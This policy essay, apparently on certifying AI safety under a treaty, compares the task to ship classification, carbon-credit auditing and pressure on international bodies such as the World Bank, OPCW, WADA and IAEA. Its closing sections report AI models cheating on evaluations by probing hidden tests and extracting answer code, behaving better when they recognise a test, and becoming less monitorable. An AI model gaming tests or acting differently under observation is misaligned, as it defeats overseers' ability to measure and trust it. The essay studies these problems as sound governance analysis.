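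Spain still lost. It had conceded that a classification society was not liable to coastal states for negligence alone, so it had to show that ABS's senior staff were reckless, and the court found too little evidence of that. The court did not decide whether the surveys were adequate or whether a classification society owes coastal states any duty at all.

The *Prestige* spill polluted Spain, France and Portugal with about 63,200 tonnes of oil, according to the IOPC Funds' *Siniestros que afectan a los FIDAC* (2025). Spain's Supreme Court put the losses at €1,439 million, but the compensation conventions limited payments from the ship's insurer and the Fund to about €172 million. A&O Shearman's *The Prestige saga* explains that the Spanish court also held the insurer liable up to its $1 billion policy limit, but the English Court of Appeal then refused to enforce the judgment.

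France and the IOPC Fund sued ABS in Bordeaux. France's highest court ruled in 2019 that ABS could not claim immunity, because its classification work was separate from any certification it did for the Bahamas, the flag state. But in February 2025 the Bordeaux court held that both claims had come too late, more than six years after the accident. By then, more than 22 years after the spill, ABS had still not had to pay for it. Both claimants have appealed.

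### Inspections by the countries at risk

Coastal states could also protect themselves by inspecting foreign ships in their ports, which is called port state control. European maritime authorities had agreed to coordinate these inspections in 1982, in the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU), so the system already existed when the *Erika* sailed.

After the *Erika* sank, the European Commission (2000) proposed to strengthen port inspections and the supervision of classification societies. MarineLink reported that European ports would refuse ships that had been repeatedly detained and flew flags with poor records, and would examine risky ships more thoroughly, including for corrosion. Mondaq's *European Maritime Safety and Oil Pollution Prevention* says that the Commission could also publish figures on the societies' performance and withdraw their recognition, and that the societies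 had to share information about their ships to make class-hopping harder. The Commission also proposed a faster phase-out of single-hull tankers. This works like a capability cap, since whether a ship has a second hull does not depend on a surveyor's judgment of its corrosion.

The Paris MoU selects ships for inspection by risk. A high-risk ship is due every five to six months, a standard-risk ship every 10 to 12 months and a low-risk ship every 24 to 36 months. The inspector first checks the certificates and the ship's general condition. A more detailed inspection can follow if there are "clear grounds" to think that the ship, its equipment or its crew fall substantially short of the conventions (Maritime Cyprus, *Loss Prevention*, 2025). Clear grounds include a crew that does not know basic safety procedures. A ship with serious faults is detained until the owner fixes them, and repeated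 detentions can lead to a ban from the region's ports.

In 2025 the authorities carried out 16,474 inspections and found faults in 9,879 of them, according to the Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026). They detained ships in 688 inspections, or 4.18 per cent, and imposed 19 bans, up from 11 in 2023. The detention rate had fallen from about 3.9 per cent in 2016 and 2017 to about 3 per cent in 2019. The Paris MoU says standards may be declining, but it could not trace the rise in detentions to any particular kind of fault.

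It also rates every flag with at least 30 inspections over three years. A flag goes on the black list if its detentions exceed

*Np* + 0.5 + 1.645√(*Np*(1 − *p*)),

where *N* is the number of inspections and *p* is an allowable detention rate of 7 per cent. The last term allows for bad luck, at a confidence level of 95 per cent. Cameroon had 138 inspections, so its limit was 15 detentions, and it had 44. To reach the white list, a flag must stay below a similar limit with the last two terms subtracted instead of added. Flags between the limits are grey. The Paris MoU rates certifiers with the same formula but a stricter *p* of 2 per cent, and counts only detentions for faults that it considers the certifier's responsibility.

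| Flag or certifier | Rating | Inspections, 2023–25 | Detentions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway (flag) | White | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% |
| Panama (flag) | White | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% |
| Comoros (flag) | Black | 254 | 59 | 23.2% |
| Cameroon (flag) | Black | 138 | 44 | 31.9% |
| ABS (certifier) | High | 6,270 | 5 | 0.1% |
| DNV (certifier) | High | 18,350 | 26 | 0.1% |
| RINA (certifier) | High | 6,878 | 25 | 0.4% |
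| Certifiers grouped as "Other" | Low | 342 | 35 | 10.2% |

These ratings affect how often inspectors visit. A ship can qualify as low-risk only if its flag is on the white list and has been through an IMO audit. An owner who chooses a strict flag can therefore save time in port, which gives flags a commercial reason to be strict. The standard for the white list is fairly generous, though, since Panama is on it even though its ships are detained more often than average.

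ABS, which passed the *Prestige*, and RINA, which passed the *Erika*, now both have the highest rating, and ABS has the best score. They may have improved a great deal since then. But port inspectors mostly find common faults, such as defective fire doors, and an inspector who spends a few hours on a loaded tanker is unlikely to find corrosion deep inside a tank.

Some evidence suggests that the inspections prevent accidents. The Tokyo MoU, the equivalent body for the Asia-Pacific region, carried out a record 35,546 inspections in 2025. It says its work has helped eliminate substandard ships, and points to a falling casualty rate that correlates strongly with the detention rate, according to World Ports' *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*. Newer ships could lower both rates on their own, so the correlation is weaker evidence than the Tokyo MoU suggests. The evidence that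 inspections expose bad certifiers is much stronger, because the inspectors examine the same ships that the certifiers passed.

### Ships that stay away from port

Port state control works only on ships that enter a port whose authorities are willing to inspect them. The "shadow fleet" consists largely of ageing tankers that carry oil in breach of sanctions, often with obscure owners and doubtful insurance. Some fly false flags, meaning they claim to be registered in a country that never registered them. No flag state is then responsible for the ship, and certificates issued in that country's name may be worthless.

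These tankers can sail along European coasts without calling at a European port. Shipping Telegraph's *Ship detention rate for 2024 rises on European port state control body* quotes the Paris MoU's leaders, commenting on the 2024 results, on the "inherent limitations" of port inspections against them. A year later, the leaders reported that the problem was growing and that tackling false flags and fraudulent certificates required global cooperation.

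Published figures can make tankers look safer than they are. In 2025 inspectors detained oil tankers in 2.7 per cent of inspections, well below the average for all ships, but operators with the most to hide had the strongest reason to avoid ports where their tankers would be inspected. Leading classification societies have legal and commercial reasons to drop sanctioned tankers, whose operators then have to look for less strict certifiers. IIMS's *Rising detention rates and recurring areas of concern* notes that a certifier needs at least 60 inspections in three years to be rated, so a new firm that certifies ships avoiding European ports may never get a rating.

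Inspectors at the destination port could help, but a government that wants the oil has less reason to detain the ship that brings it. The law of the sea allowed France to prosecute those responsible for the *Erika* after serious damage occurred, even though the ship sank outside French territorial waters. That law gives coastal states much less power over a passing ship that has not yet caused pollution.

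A country can also refuse a ship too late to keep its oil off the beaches, as Spain did with the tanker *Prestige*. When the ship began to leak, its captain asked for shelter in a Spanish port. Spanish officials refused and had the ship taken farther out to sea, where it broke up, according to The Maritime Executive's *Spanish Supreme Court Confirms $1.9B Judgement for Prestige Spill* (2018).

### Carbon credits

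The Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) let projects in developing countries earn credits for reducing emissions. A wind farm in India, for example, could earn one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide it avoided by replacing coal power. A European company could buy the credit and use it to cover a tonne of its own emissions. This made sense only if the project was "additional", meaning that it would not have gone ahead without the credits. If the developer would have built the wind farm anyway, the sale allowed an extra tonne of emissions with no extra reduction to offset it.

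Private auditors had to decide whether a project was additional. The CDM's Executive Board accredited the auditors, but each project's developer chose and paid its own. An auditor checked the plan before the Board registered the project, and the emission reductions before the Board issued credits. Large projects generally needed a different firm for the second check. The Board could review and reject a project that an auditor had approved.

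The Board did discipline some of the biggest firms. It suspended the Norwegian company DNV in November 2008, the British arm of the Swiss-based group SGS in September 2009 and Germany's TÜV SÜD in March 2010. Its concerns included whether the firms had used qualified staff and reviewed projects properly. DNV and SGS had their accreditation back within a few months. The suspensions show that an international body could act against large certifiers, but they dealt mainly with the firms' procedures, which the Board could check much more easily than whether a particular wind farm had needed the money.

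DNV is also the classification society with only 26 certifier-related detentions in 18,350 port inspections. Different staff did the two jobs, more than a decade apart, so the comparison is far from a fair experiment, but it makes it less convincing to explain the results simply by some firms being honest and others dishonest. A ship's surveyor knows that an inspector in Rotterdam may check the same lifeboat next month, whereas no inspector could observe what would have happened if the wind farm had never received any credits.

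The best-known attempt to estimate the damage is *How additional is the Clean Development Mechanism?* (2016), which the German research group Öko-Institut led for the European Commission. For each type of project, the researchers examined the rules for proving additionality and for calculating what emissions would have been without the project, and considered whether credits were worth enough to change an investor's decision. Selling credits could lead investors to fund a project that captured methane, but usually added little to the income of a wind farm or hydroelectric dam.

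They concluded that 85 per cent of the projects they covered, and 73 per cent of the credits those projects could supply from 2013 to 2020, had a low likelihood of representing real reductions that were not overestimated. Only 2 per cent of projects and 7 per cent of credits had a high likelihood. These judgements apply to types of project, so the share of individual projects that auditors wrongly passed may not be exactly 85 per cent. The auditors were also only part of the cause, because the Board had approved the methods they applied. An honest auditor using a lax method would still pass projects that should have failed.

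The Paris Agreement Crediting Mechanism, the successor to the Clean Development Mechanism, has stricter rules. Developers must compare a project with a baseline below business as usual, which should reduce the number of credits. The mechanism also has a formal process for appeals and complaints. But developers still choose and pay the auditors.

The Paris Agreement's change in accounting may matter more. Under Kyoto, developing countries had no emission limits, so a host country lost nothing by approving a bad credit. Under Paris, almost every country has a target. If a host authorises credits for use towards another country's target, it must add the same tonnes back to its own emissions. A government that approves worthless credits will then have to find real reductions elsewhere, which gives it a reason to question the auditor. This protection is much weaker if the host's target is so loose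 that the country would meet it anyway.

### Who had a reason to check?

A wrongly certified ship can ruin a coastline, but the coastal country also controls ports. It can inspect the ship, detain it and publish the certifier's name without the flag state's consent. In a CDM sale, by contrast, almost everyone involved gained. The developer earned money, the auditor earned a fee and the buyer got a cheap credit. A false credit slightly increased warming, but that harm was spread over the whole world, so no country had enough at stake in one credit to send its own inspector.

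This difference helps explain why shipping developed a large system of repeat inspections while the CDM relied on its central board. Ships are also much easier to examine than claims about what would have happened without a project. Exposure to harm gave governments a reason to improve inspections after each disaster, but it did not guarantee good ones, since the *Erika* and the *Prestige* sank years after port state control began.

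An unsafe AI system could do concentrated harm, as a shipwreck does, so the countries at risk would have strong reason to check its certificate. But a system running in a foreign data centre can affect them without entering their territory, much as a shadow tanker can pass their coast without calling at their ports. If certification is left to the developer's home state, these countries will have no equivalent of a port inspection for checking the system themselves.

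## Have international bodies been able to rule against powerful members?

Countries that cannot inspect a foreign AI system themselves would depend on the treaty body to deny certification to a dangerous one. The body's officials would have to be able to report a finding that a powerful member disliked, and the finding would have to change what that member did. An organisation can be able to report such findings without being able to change a member's behaviour. In 2003, for example, the UN's nuclear inspectors publicly contradicted the United States about Iraq, but the United States still invaded.

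Few international bodies license products, so most of the evidence comes from bodies that do related work, such as ranking economies, inspecting weapons or testing athletes for drugs.

### China's place in a World Bank ranking

From 2003 the World Bank published *Doing Business*, a regular report that ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to start and run a company. It eventually covered 190 countries, and its staff processed about 490,000 pieces of data a year. A high rank gave a country no legal rights, but governments cared about their rank and complained when it was low.

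China complained repeatedly in 2017 about its rank of 78th in the World Bank's *Doing Business* report. In *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*, Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021) reconstructed what happened next. The Bank had hired their law firm, WilmerHale, and they interviewed more than three dozen current and former Bank employees and reviewed 80,000 documents.

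On 16 October 2017 the report's managers approved a final version in which China fell to 85th. China's rules had improved, but less than those of similarly ranked countries. The next day, aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked the team to calculate China's score with Hong Kong included. Hong Kong ranked fifth, and adding it would have lifted China to 70th. On 18 October Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, took over the matter and rejected adding Hong Kong for political reasons. She asked the team to try using only the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's scores, but that would have raised other countries too.

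A few of the team's managers then looked for figures that were open to "reasonable question" and that they could change without affecting the rest of the report. They found three, on starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes. For example, experts disagreed about the effect of a Chinese law on secured loans, so the managers gave China a higher score for it. The changes raised China's overall score by almost one point and returned the country to 78th place, its rank in the report the Bank published on 31 October.

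The Bank was asking its members for more capital, and its leaders needed China's cooperation. Georgieva told the investigators that the Bank would have been in "very deep trouble" if the campaign had missed its goals. The head of the research department recalled that she had thanked him for doing his "bit for multilateralism". Machen and colleagues stressed that they were not accusing Chinese officials of anything improper. The officials had pressed their case, as other governments did, and the Bank's own managers acted on it.

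In 2019 the team drafted a list of the countries that had improved most, with Jordan first and Saudi Arabia second. Simeon Djankov, who had helped found the report and now directed the department, told the team to find a way to move Jordan down. He sent an employee to check Jordan's figures, but they were correct, so the team raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. Saudi Arabia was paying the Bank for advice on economic reform, including on subjects the report measured, so the Bank was in effect grading its own client. Djankov said the idea had come from two senior officials in the Bank's Middle East section, who denied it. He also had the team withhold credit for three reforms in Azerbaijan, whose government he distrusted, although the staff had checked its data and found most of the reforms genuine.

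### Why the staff complied

For the World Bank's *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020), internal auditors interviewed 15 members of the Doing Business team. Nine said they had felt pressure to manipulate data, and eight of the nine said they had done it.

The team was supposed to review every score in three stages. For the 2020 edition, it missed a review in only one of 2,221 cases before circulating the draft within the Bank. The improper changes came later, when the team was supposed to be correcting errors. Five of the nine that staff later reported went through all three stages. The review could catch an analyst's careless mistakes, but it was a weak check on these changes because the people responsible for it were under orders themselves.

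Employees told Machen and colleagues that they could not challenge the Bank's president or chief executive without risking their jobs. Some were on short contracts and would have lost the right to live in the United States along with their jobs. Djankov had told a team meeting that he had contacts in the ethics office and would find out who complained. The staff took their concerns to the department's management only in June 2020, after Djankov had left the Bank.

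That December the Bank published corrections showing that China should have ranked 85th in the 2018 report and that Saudi Arabia should not have been the most improved economy in the 2020 report (Taipei Times, 2020). China's false rank had stood for more than three years. In September 2021 the Bank ended *Doing Business* (World Bank, 2021).

The people named in the investigation disputed it. Kim said his aides might have mistaken his wish to know China's rank for an instruction to improve it, though he thought it unlikely that they had acted on their own. The investigators found no proof that he had ordered any change. Djankov denied any part in revising the 2018 report, but emails showed him approving the new figures. Georgieva, by then head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her in *Statement by IMF Managing Director Kristalina Georgieva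 on the Report on Investigation* (2021).

The IMF's board then did its own review and concluded that the evidence "did not conclusively demonstrate" that Georgieva had played an improper role. It expressed full confidence in her (Kurtenbach, 2021, *IMF backs Kristalina Georgieva after report she had ranking data manipulated*). This leaves her personal responsibility in dispute, but not the false ranking, which the Bank had already corrected.

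The Bank replaced the report with Business Ready, or B-READY. According to the World Bank's *More about us*, the new project has written procedures, keeps a record of changes to its data and publishes enough of the data for outsiders to reproduce the results. Governments can fill in the questionnaires, but the team calculates scores from the answers of private experts and firms. B-READY gives no overall score and instead sorts economies into five groups on each of three broad measures and ten topics, so altering one figure no longer moves a country up a single well-known ranking.

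Publishing the data would help an AI certifier, at least where security allowed it. But a developer that wants to release a system needs a yes or a no, so dropping the overall score would not help, and all the pressure that B-READY spreads over 13 results would fall on that one decision.

### Removing the official in charge

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects states' chemical facilities and verifies that they have destroyed their weapons. José Bustani, a Brazilian, became its first director-general in 1997. In May 2000 the member states reappointed him by acclamation for a term due to end in May 2005.

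On 28 February 2002 the American representative criticised Bustani's management and asked him to resign. He refused, and the United States asked the Executive Council, the smaller body that supervises the organisation between full meetings, to pass a motion of no confidence in him. According to the ILO Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232*, 17 members supported the motion, five opposed it and 18 abstained. It failed because it needed the support of two-thirds of all 41 members. The United States then called for a special session of all member states, which dismissed Bustani on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions.

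He was dismissed because the Council and the full conference treated abstentions differently. In the Council, an abstention had the same effect as a vote against. The conference ignored abstentions and required two-thirds of the states that voted yes or no. Fewer than half of the states present voted to dismiss him, but they made up 87 per cent of those voting yes or no. Governments that wanted neither to back the United States nor to offend it could abstain and let the motion pass.

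The United States accused Bustani of poor financial management, secrecy and damaging staff morale. The OPCW later argued that some members had doubts about him in 2000 and reappointed him only because there was no other candidate. Bustani claimed the organisation had given in to an American threat to withhold contributions. In later interviews he said the United States wanted him out because he was trying to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which would have sent his inspectors there and weakened the case for war.

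Bustani took the OPCW to the tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. The OPCW argued that the dismissal was a political decision outside the tribunal's power. In July 2003 the tribunal rejected this argument and set the dismissal aside. It called the reasons given "extremely vague" and found that he had had no fair procedure in which to defend himself. It reasoned that if member states could dismiss the head of an organisation whenever they liked, officials would be vulnerable to "pressures and to political change". It did not rule on the alleged funding threat, but found that the conference had acted at the "insistent request" of the United States.

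The OPCW had to pay Bustani's salary for the rest of his term, less what it had already paid him on his departure, plus €50,000 in damages and €5,000 in costs. He had not asked for his job back, and a successor had been doing it for about a year. The judgment may make a future conference more careful, but any state that wanted Bustani gone had still succeeded, and the organisation paid the bill of about three years' salary.

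Nothing in the judgment suggests that OPCW inspectors changed a finding, under Bustani or afterwards. The danger is that his dismissal will deter his successors from opposing powerful members. The treaty already forbade the director-general and the inspectors to take instructions from any government, but this did not protect Bustani.

### The Moscow laboratory

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) sets the drug-testing rules for international sport and accredits laboratories, while national agencies collect many of the samples. Russia's only accredited laboratory was in Moscow, so the world's sports bodies relied on a certifier that the Russian government could easily influence.

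The Court of Arbitration for Sport's award in *WADA v. RUSADA* (2020) sets out how the laboratory hid positive tests, drawing on an investigation that Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor, had carried out for WADA:

1. The laboratory screened an athlete's urine sample.
2. If the sample looked positive, a go-between obtained the athlete's name from RUSADA, the national anti-doping agency.
3. Russia's deputy sports minister decided whether to protect the athlete.
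4. If he did, the laboratory stopped testing, reported the sample to WADA as negative and falsified its own records to match.

At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, staff passed sample bottles through a hole in the laboratory wall at night and replaced the urine with clean urine.

Journalists and insiders exposed the scheme. A German television documentary in December 2014 led WADA to set up a commission, whose November 2015 report confirmed widespread cheating. WADA then suspended the laboratory's accreditation and declared RUSADA in breach of the rules. In May 2016 the laboratory's former director, Grigory Rodchenkov, described the state's role to *The New York Times*. In October 2017 a whistleblower gave WADA a copy of the laboratory's database covering January 2012 to August 2015.

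WADA set two conditions for reinstating RUSADA. Russia had to give it access to the original data and stored samples, which WADA wanted so that it could prove cases against individual athletes, and had to publicly accept McLaren's findings. Russian officials replied that the samples were evidence in a criminal investigation. In May 2018 WADA's compliance committee unanimously recommended against reinstatement because Russia had met neither condition. In June WADA offered to treat the access condition as met if Russian investigators agreed unconditionally to hand over the material. In September Russia's sports minister gave a conditional promise. A week later WADA reinstated RUSADA and gave Russia until the end of the year to hand over the data.

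This looks like erosion, since WADA gave up a little more each time Russia refused. But WADA had waited years for the material without success, and the compromise gave it the power to act if Russia cheated again. WADA (2021) explained that it had no proper legal basis for punishing breaches before new rules took effect in April 2018, and the compromise made handing over the data a condition under those rules.

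Russia missed the deadline, then let WADA's experts copy more than 23 terabytes of data in January 2019. The experts compared the data with the whistleblower's older copy and found that someone had deleted and altered records, some while the WADA team was there copying them. Someone had also planted messages to suggest that Rodchenkov had run an extortion scheme. Russia's Investigative Committee, a police agency that answers to the president, controlled the laboratory at the time. RUSADA blamed routine maintenance and unstable computers, but the court had no doubt that the changes were deliberate.

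### Why four years became two

WADA proposed four years of penalties in December 2019. RUSADA disputed them, so WADA had to bring the case to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS). The penalties could not take effect until the court had ruled, although news reports often call the case an appeal. The judges unanimously found RUSADA in breach and imposed penalties from 17 December 2020 until 16 December 2022 (Court of Arbitration for Sport, 2020).

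| | What WADA sought | What the court ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Four years | Two years |
| Events | Olympics, Paralympics, Youth Olympics, world championships and other major multi-sport events | Olympics, Paralympics and world championships |
| Government officials | A very broad ban on attending | A ban on listed senior groups, unless the host country's leader invited them |
| Flag | No Russian flag at the events, even among spectators | No flag in official areas, but spectators could bring one |
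| Athletes | Only as neutrals, if they could show that the breach did not implicate them | As neutrals, with limited use of Russia's name and colours |

The court accepted that the breach was extremely serious and that it could have imposed four years of penalties. It chose two years after considering the usual periods for such breaches, the combined weight of the penalties and WADA's statement that it meant the penalties to cover only one summer and one winter Olympics. WADA complained that the judges had not fully explained the reduction.

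The shorter period still covered one Summer and one Winter Games, because the pandemic had moved the Tokyo Games to 2021 and the Beijing Winter Games followed in February 2022. The narrower terms may have mattered more. Russian athletes competed in national colours under the initials of their Olympic committee, and President Vladimir Putin attended the opening in Beijing at the invitation of China's president.

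The ruling had force even though the court could not give orders to the Russian government, because it could give orders to the sports bodies that had signed WADA's rules, and those bodies controlled something Russia wanted. The International AI Organization proposed by Trager and colleagues would similarly rely on other states' trade restrictions.

The court also held RUSADA responsible for delivering authentic data even if others had tampered with it. RUSADA argued that it did not control the laboratory. The judges answered that the system would be "toothless" if a national agency could escape by blaming its government, because that would give the least honest governments the most protection. This rule would suit an AI treaty that left testing to national bodies. A national body would keep its delegated role only if its results were true, so the treaty body would not have to prove which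 official changed a file.

But the rule applied only once WADA knew about the fraud. Without the documentary, Rodchenkov and the leaked database, the Moscow laboratory might have kept falsely reporting samples as clean for years. Urine tests are also much better understood than tests of AI alignment.

### Iraq

On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), reported to the UN Security Council on three months of inspections in Iraq. His staff had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites and found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. He also rejected two of the main American arguments. He said that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries, and that aluminium tubes the United States had linked to uranium enrichment were more likely parts for rockets.

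Hans Blix, who led the inspections for chemical and biological weapons, was less certain. He had found no stockpiles but still had unanswered questions and thought his work would take months. Vice President Dick Cheney said publicly on 16 March that ElBaradei was wrong. The invasion began four days later. In 2004 the American-led Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991.

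The inspectors reached the right answer on the nuclear question and announced it against the wishes of the United States, the world's most powerful state. They had been in the buildings and could describe what they had seen. Several Security Council members also wanted the inspections to continue. But the United States did not need the inspectors' approval to go to war. It was willing to act without a further Council resolution, and nobody could stop it.

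The United States later opposed a third term for ElBaradei, but few other members of the IAEA's board agreed, and the board reappointed him in 2005. The number of governments prepared to defend each man explains the different outcomes for ElBaradei and Bustani better than their legal protection does.

In Iraq, the powerful state wanted the inspectors to find a fault, while the state they were inspecting wanted a clean report. Certification would be different because a state that wants its own AI system approved would be both powerful and in control of the system, as Russia controlled its laboratory.

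### Changing the standard instead

A state can avoid an unwelcome finding by keeping the standard weak. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety sets general duties for countries with nuclear power stations. It has no inspectors. Instead, members review one another's reports every three years.

After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Switzerland proposed a binding amendment requiring new nuclear plants to be designed to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases that would contaminate land outside the plant for a long time. Operators would also have had to use these aims to identify improvements to existing plants. This last requirement mattered most to countries with many old reactors, because it could have meant expensive changes.

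The members met in Vienna on 9 February 2015 to decide on the amendment. The United States and Russia were among its opponents. If the members could not reach consensus, the convention allowed two-thirds of all members to adopt the amendment, but it would have bound only the states that ratified it. The supporters did not force a vote, and all the states present instead agreed on the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which has similar aims but is not legally binding. Under the declaration, existing plants should receive safety improvements that are "reasonably practicable or achievable".

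The declaration applied at once, and members agreed to report on it in their reviews. An amendment would have taken years to ratify and might have created different duties for the states that accepted it and those that did not. But the stronger duty does not exist without an amendment, so reviewers cannot find a country in breach of it. Lax methods limited the Clean Development Mechanism's auditors in a similar way.

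Powerful states may prefer this kind of pressure because nobody has to falsify a result or dismiss an official. They can also apply it openly, before any particular system is under review, and present it as ordinary negotiation, which it partly is.

### Stone's account of informal control

In *Controlling Institutions* (2011), the political scientist Randall Stone tries to explain why powerful states join organisations whose rules give them less control than they might be able to demand. He argues that international organisations run on formal rules that give weaker members a real say in ordinary business, and on informal practices that let the leading state take over when its most important interests are at stake. Weaker members accept this because the organisation is still useful to them most of the time, and because the leading state could otherwise leave or act alone. The leading state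 holds back in ordinary cases because an organisation that always obeyed it would lose its legitimacy and much of its value.

Stone studied the IMF, the World Trade Organization and the European Union. His most detailed evidence is on IMF loans. He found that the United States usually stayed out of the details but obtained easier treatment for borrowers it considered important.

Bustani's removal fits this account fairly well. The United States tried a private request before it asked for a vote, and the 43 abstentions look like the toleration that Stone describes. The Iraq case fits only in part, because the United States had an enormous interest in the inspectors' findings and still could not change them. In Stone's theory, a leading state's informal influence comes from its ability to act alone. Here that influence failed, and the United States acted alone.

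The *Doing Business* case suggests that his account should be broader. China had influence because the World Bank's managers needed its support that year, even though it was not the Bank's leading member and its officials apparently did not have to threaten anyone. An AI treaty body could similarly need the support of any state that hosts a leading developer, especially when the state's contribution is due or it is deciding whether to stay in the treaty.

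Stone's theory explains the Russian case least well. Russia had little informal influence over WADA and resorted to fraud, and a state that can tamper with the evidence does not need to persuade the people who judge it.

### Lall's evidence on independence

These cases became public because something went wrong, so they are a poor guide to how often international bodies resist pressure. In *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017), the political scientist Ranjit Lall studied a larger group of about 50 international organisations. He measured their performance using donor governments' evaluations of the agencies they funded, including evaluations by Britain and Australia, and compared those scores with each organisation's independence from governments, both on paper and in practice.

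Organisations with more independence in practice performed better, but independence on paper made no clear difference. Lall concludes that the main threat to performance comes from governments pursuing their narrow interests, not from officials who escape control. He also compared food security agencies in detail, and in *Making International Institutions Work* (2023) he extended the argument to other organisations, including health agencies.

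According to Lall, officials gain practical independence in two ways. They form lasting alliances with groups outside national governments, such as charities, companies and other international bodies, which can give them information and money and defend them in a dispute. They also gain independence when their work is technically complex, because governments then find it harder to direct.

Lall's figures have limits. Successful organisations may earn more freedom, so causation could run the other way. Lall tried to account for this statistically, but that is difficult with so few organisations. The performance scores came from donor governments, which may favour agencies that share their priorities. Most of the organisations deliver aid or advice, and few ever have to refuse a powerful member something it badly wants, so a good score is weak evidence that they could.

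The cases support his point about formal rules. The chemical weapons treaty guaranteed Bustani's independence, and the World Bank had a thorough review process. Support from allies seems to have mattered more. Journalists and whistleblowers gave WADA evidence that its own system had missed, and other governments protected ElBaradei. The *Doing Business* staff, by contrast, told investigators they had felt unable to turn to anyone in the Bank for support.

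The evidence on technical complexity is mixed. It probably helped ElBaradei, because few politicians could argue with his inspectors about the dimensions of a rocket tube. At the World Bank, it helped the people who wanted to change the result. The managers had looked for changes they could plausibly defend, and hardly anyone outside the team could have noticed three altered figures among 490,000. Complexity protects a finding if the experts are free to defend it, but it also makes changes easier to hide if their managers want a different answer.

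## Is an alignment certificate more exposed to pressure than an aircraft certificate?

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for AI regulation modelled on the FAA, which certifies aircraft. Qualified third parties would test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. Amodei also asks for protection against political favouritism, so he evidently expects people to pressure whoever makes these decisions.

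The test for loss of control would come close to certifying alignment. Boeing, FAA managers and Congress all loosened aircraft certification in places, even though it had decades of detailed rules and a regulator with legal powers behind it. An alignment certifier would start with far fewer rules and much less legal power.

### The standard

Aircraft certifiers can often compare a result with a numerical target. Under FAA guidance, for example, manufacturers are asked to show that a catastrophic failure is likely to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) describes another set of aerospace audits, dating from the 1960s, that examine how an aircraft's components work together. The auditors must be independent, follow a recognised standard and test at the level where the fault could occur, which means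 testing the whole system when the fault could arise there.

AI has little that compares. Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents on AI audits and found only 58 that dealt with how the parts of a system interact. Almost two-thirds of those proposed an approach instead of applying an existing one. The search ended in November 2024, so it missed two years of newer work, but the gap it found was very large.

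Detailed rules did not prevent the MAX crashes, but they helped investigators show what had gone wrong. Boeing's ten-second simulator result clearly conflicted with the FAA's four-second assumption, so it would have been a problem for Boeing as soon as the FAA learned of it. Under a vague standard, an applicant could disclose every result and then argue about what it meant.

A June 2026 measurement shows how much room there is for that argument. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of software task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it used its interim submissions to get information about hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that gave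 the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR counted these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

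The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Suppose a treaty set a limit of 40 hours, an invented figure. The model would pass under METR's usual method and fail under the other two. Each method is defensible, because a model that cheats has not done the task, but a model that can break into its own test has shown a skill that matters a great deal for safety. The applicant could get its certificate without falsifying anything, just by persuading the certifier to keep the method that gives the lowest number.

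METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The outside evaluator therefore relied partly on the applicant's own figures, even though it was testing capability, which is easier to measure than alignment.

People who agree about the results may still disagree about how much risk is acceptable. In November 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the right choices could make the risks of AI "very small". Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei had asserted this without really arguing for it, and called even Anthropic's idea of best practice "woefully inadequate". Aviation experts have disputes too, but they agree on what counts as a crash.

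### Systems that recognise a test

Unlike an aircraft wing, an AI model may behave differently if it can tell that someone is testing it. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that this Anthropic model called out its evaluators or refused to answer in about 13 per cent of cases. Anthropic found that the model generally behaved unusually well once it recognised a test. The 13 per cent covers only cases in which the model revealed its suspicion, so it could have suspected a test more often.

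Anthropic then weakened the patterns inside the model that seemed to represent suspicion of a test, and in some cases the model behaved badly more often. It still did at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognising tests explained only part of its improvement. Anthropic thought the model was probably paying more attention to its ethical principles during tests, rather than trying to fool anyone. But the company could not rule out that recognising tests partly explained the low rates of deception it had measured.

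In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that training to reduce covert misbehaviour also made models more likely to recognise a test, which made the improvement harder to interpret. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, its most advanced released model, was less monitorable, meaning that overseers could learn less from watching how it worked.

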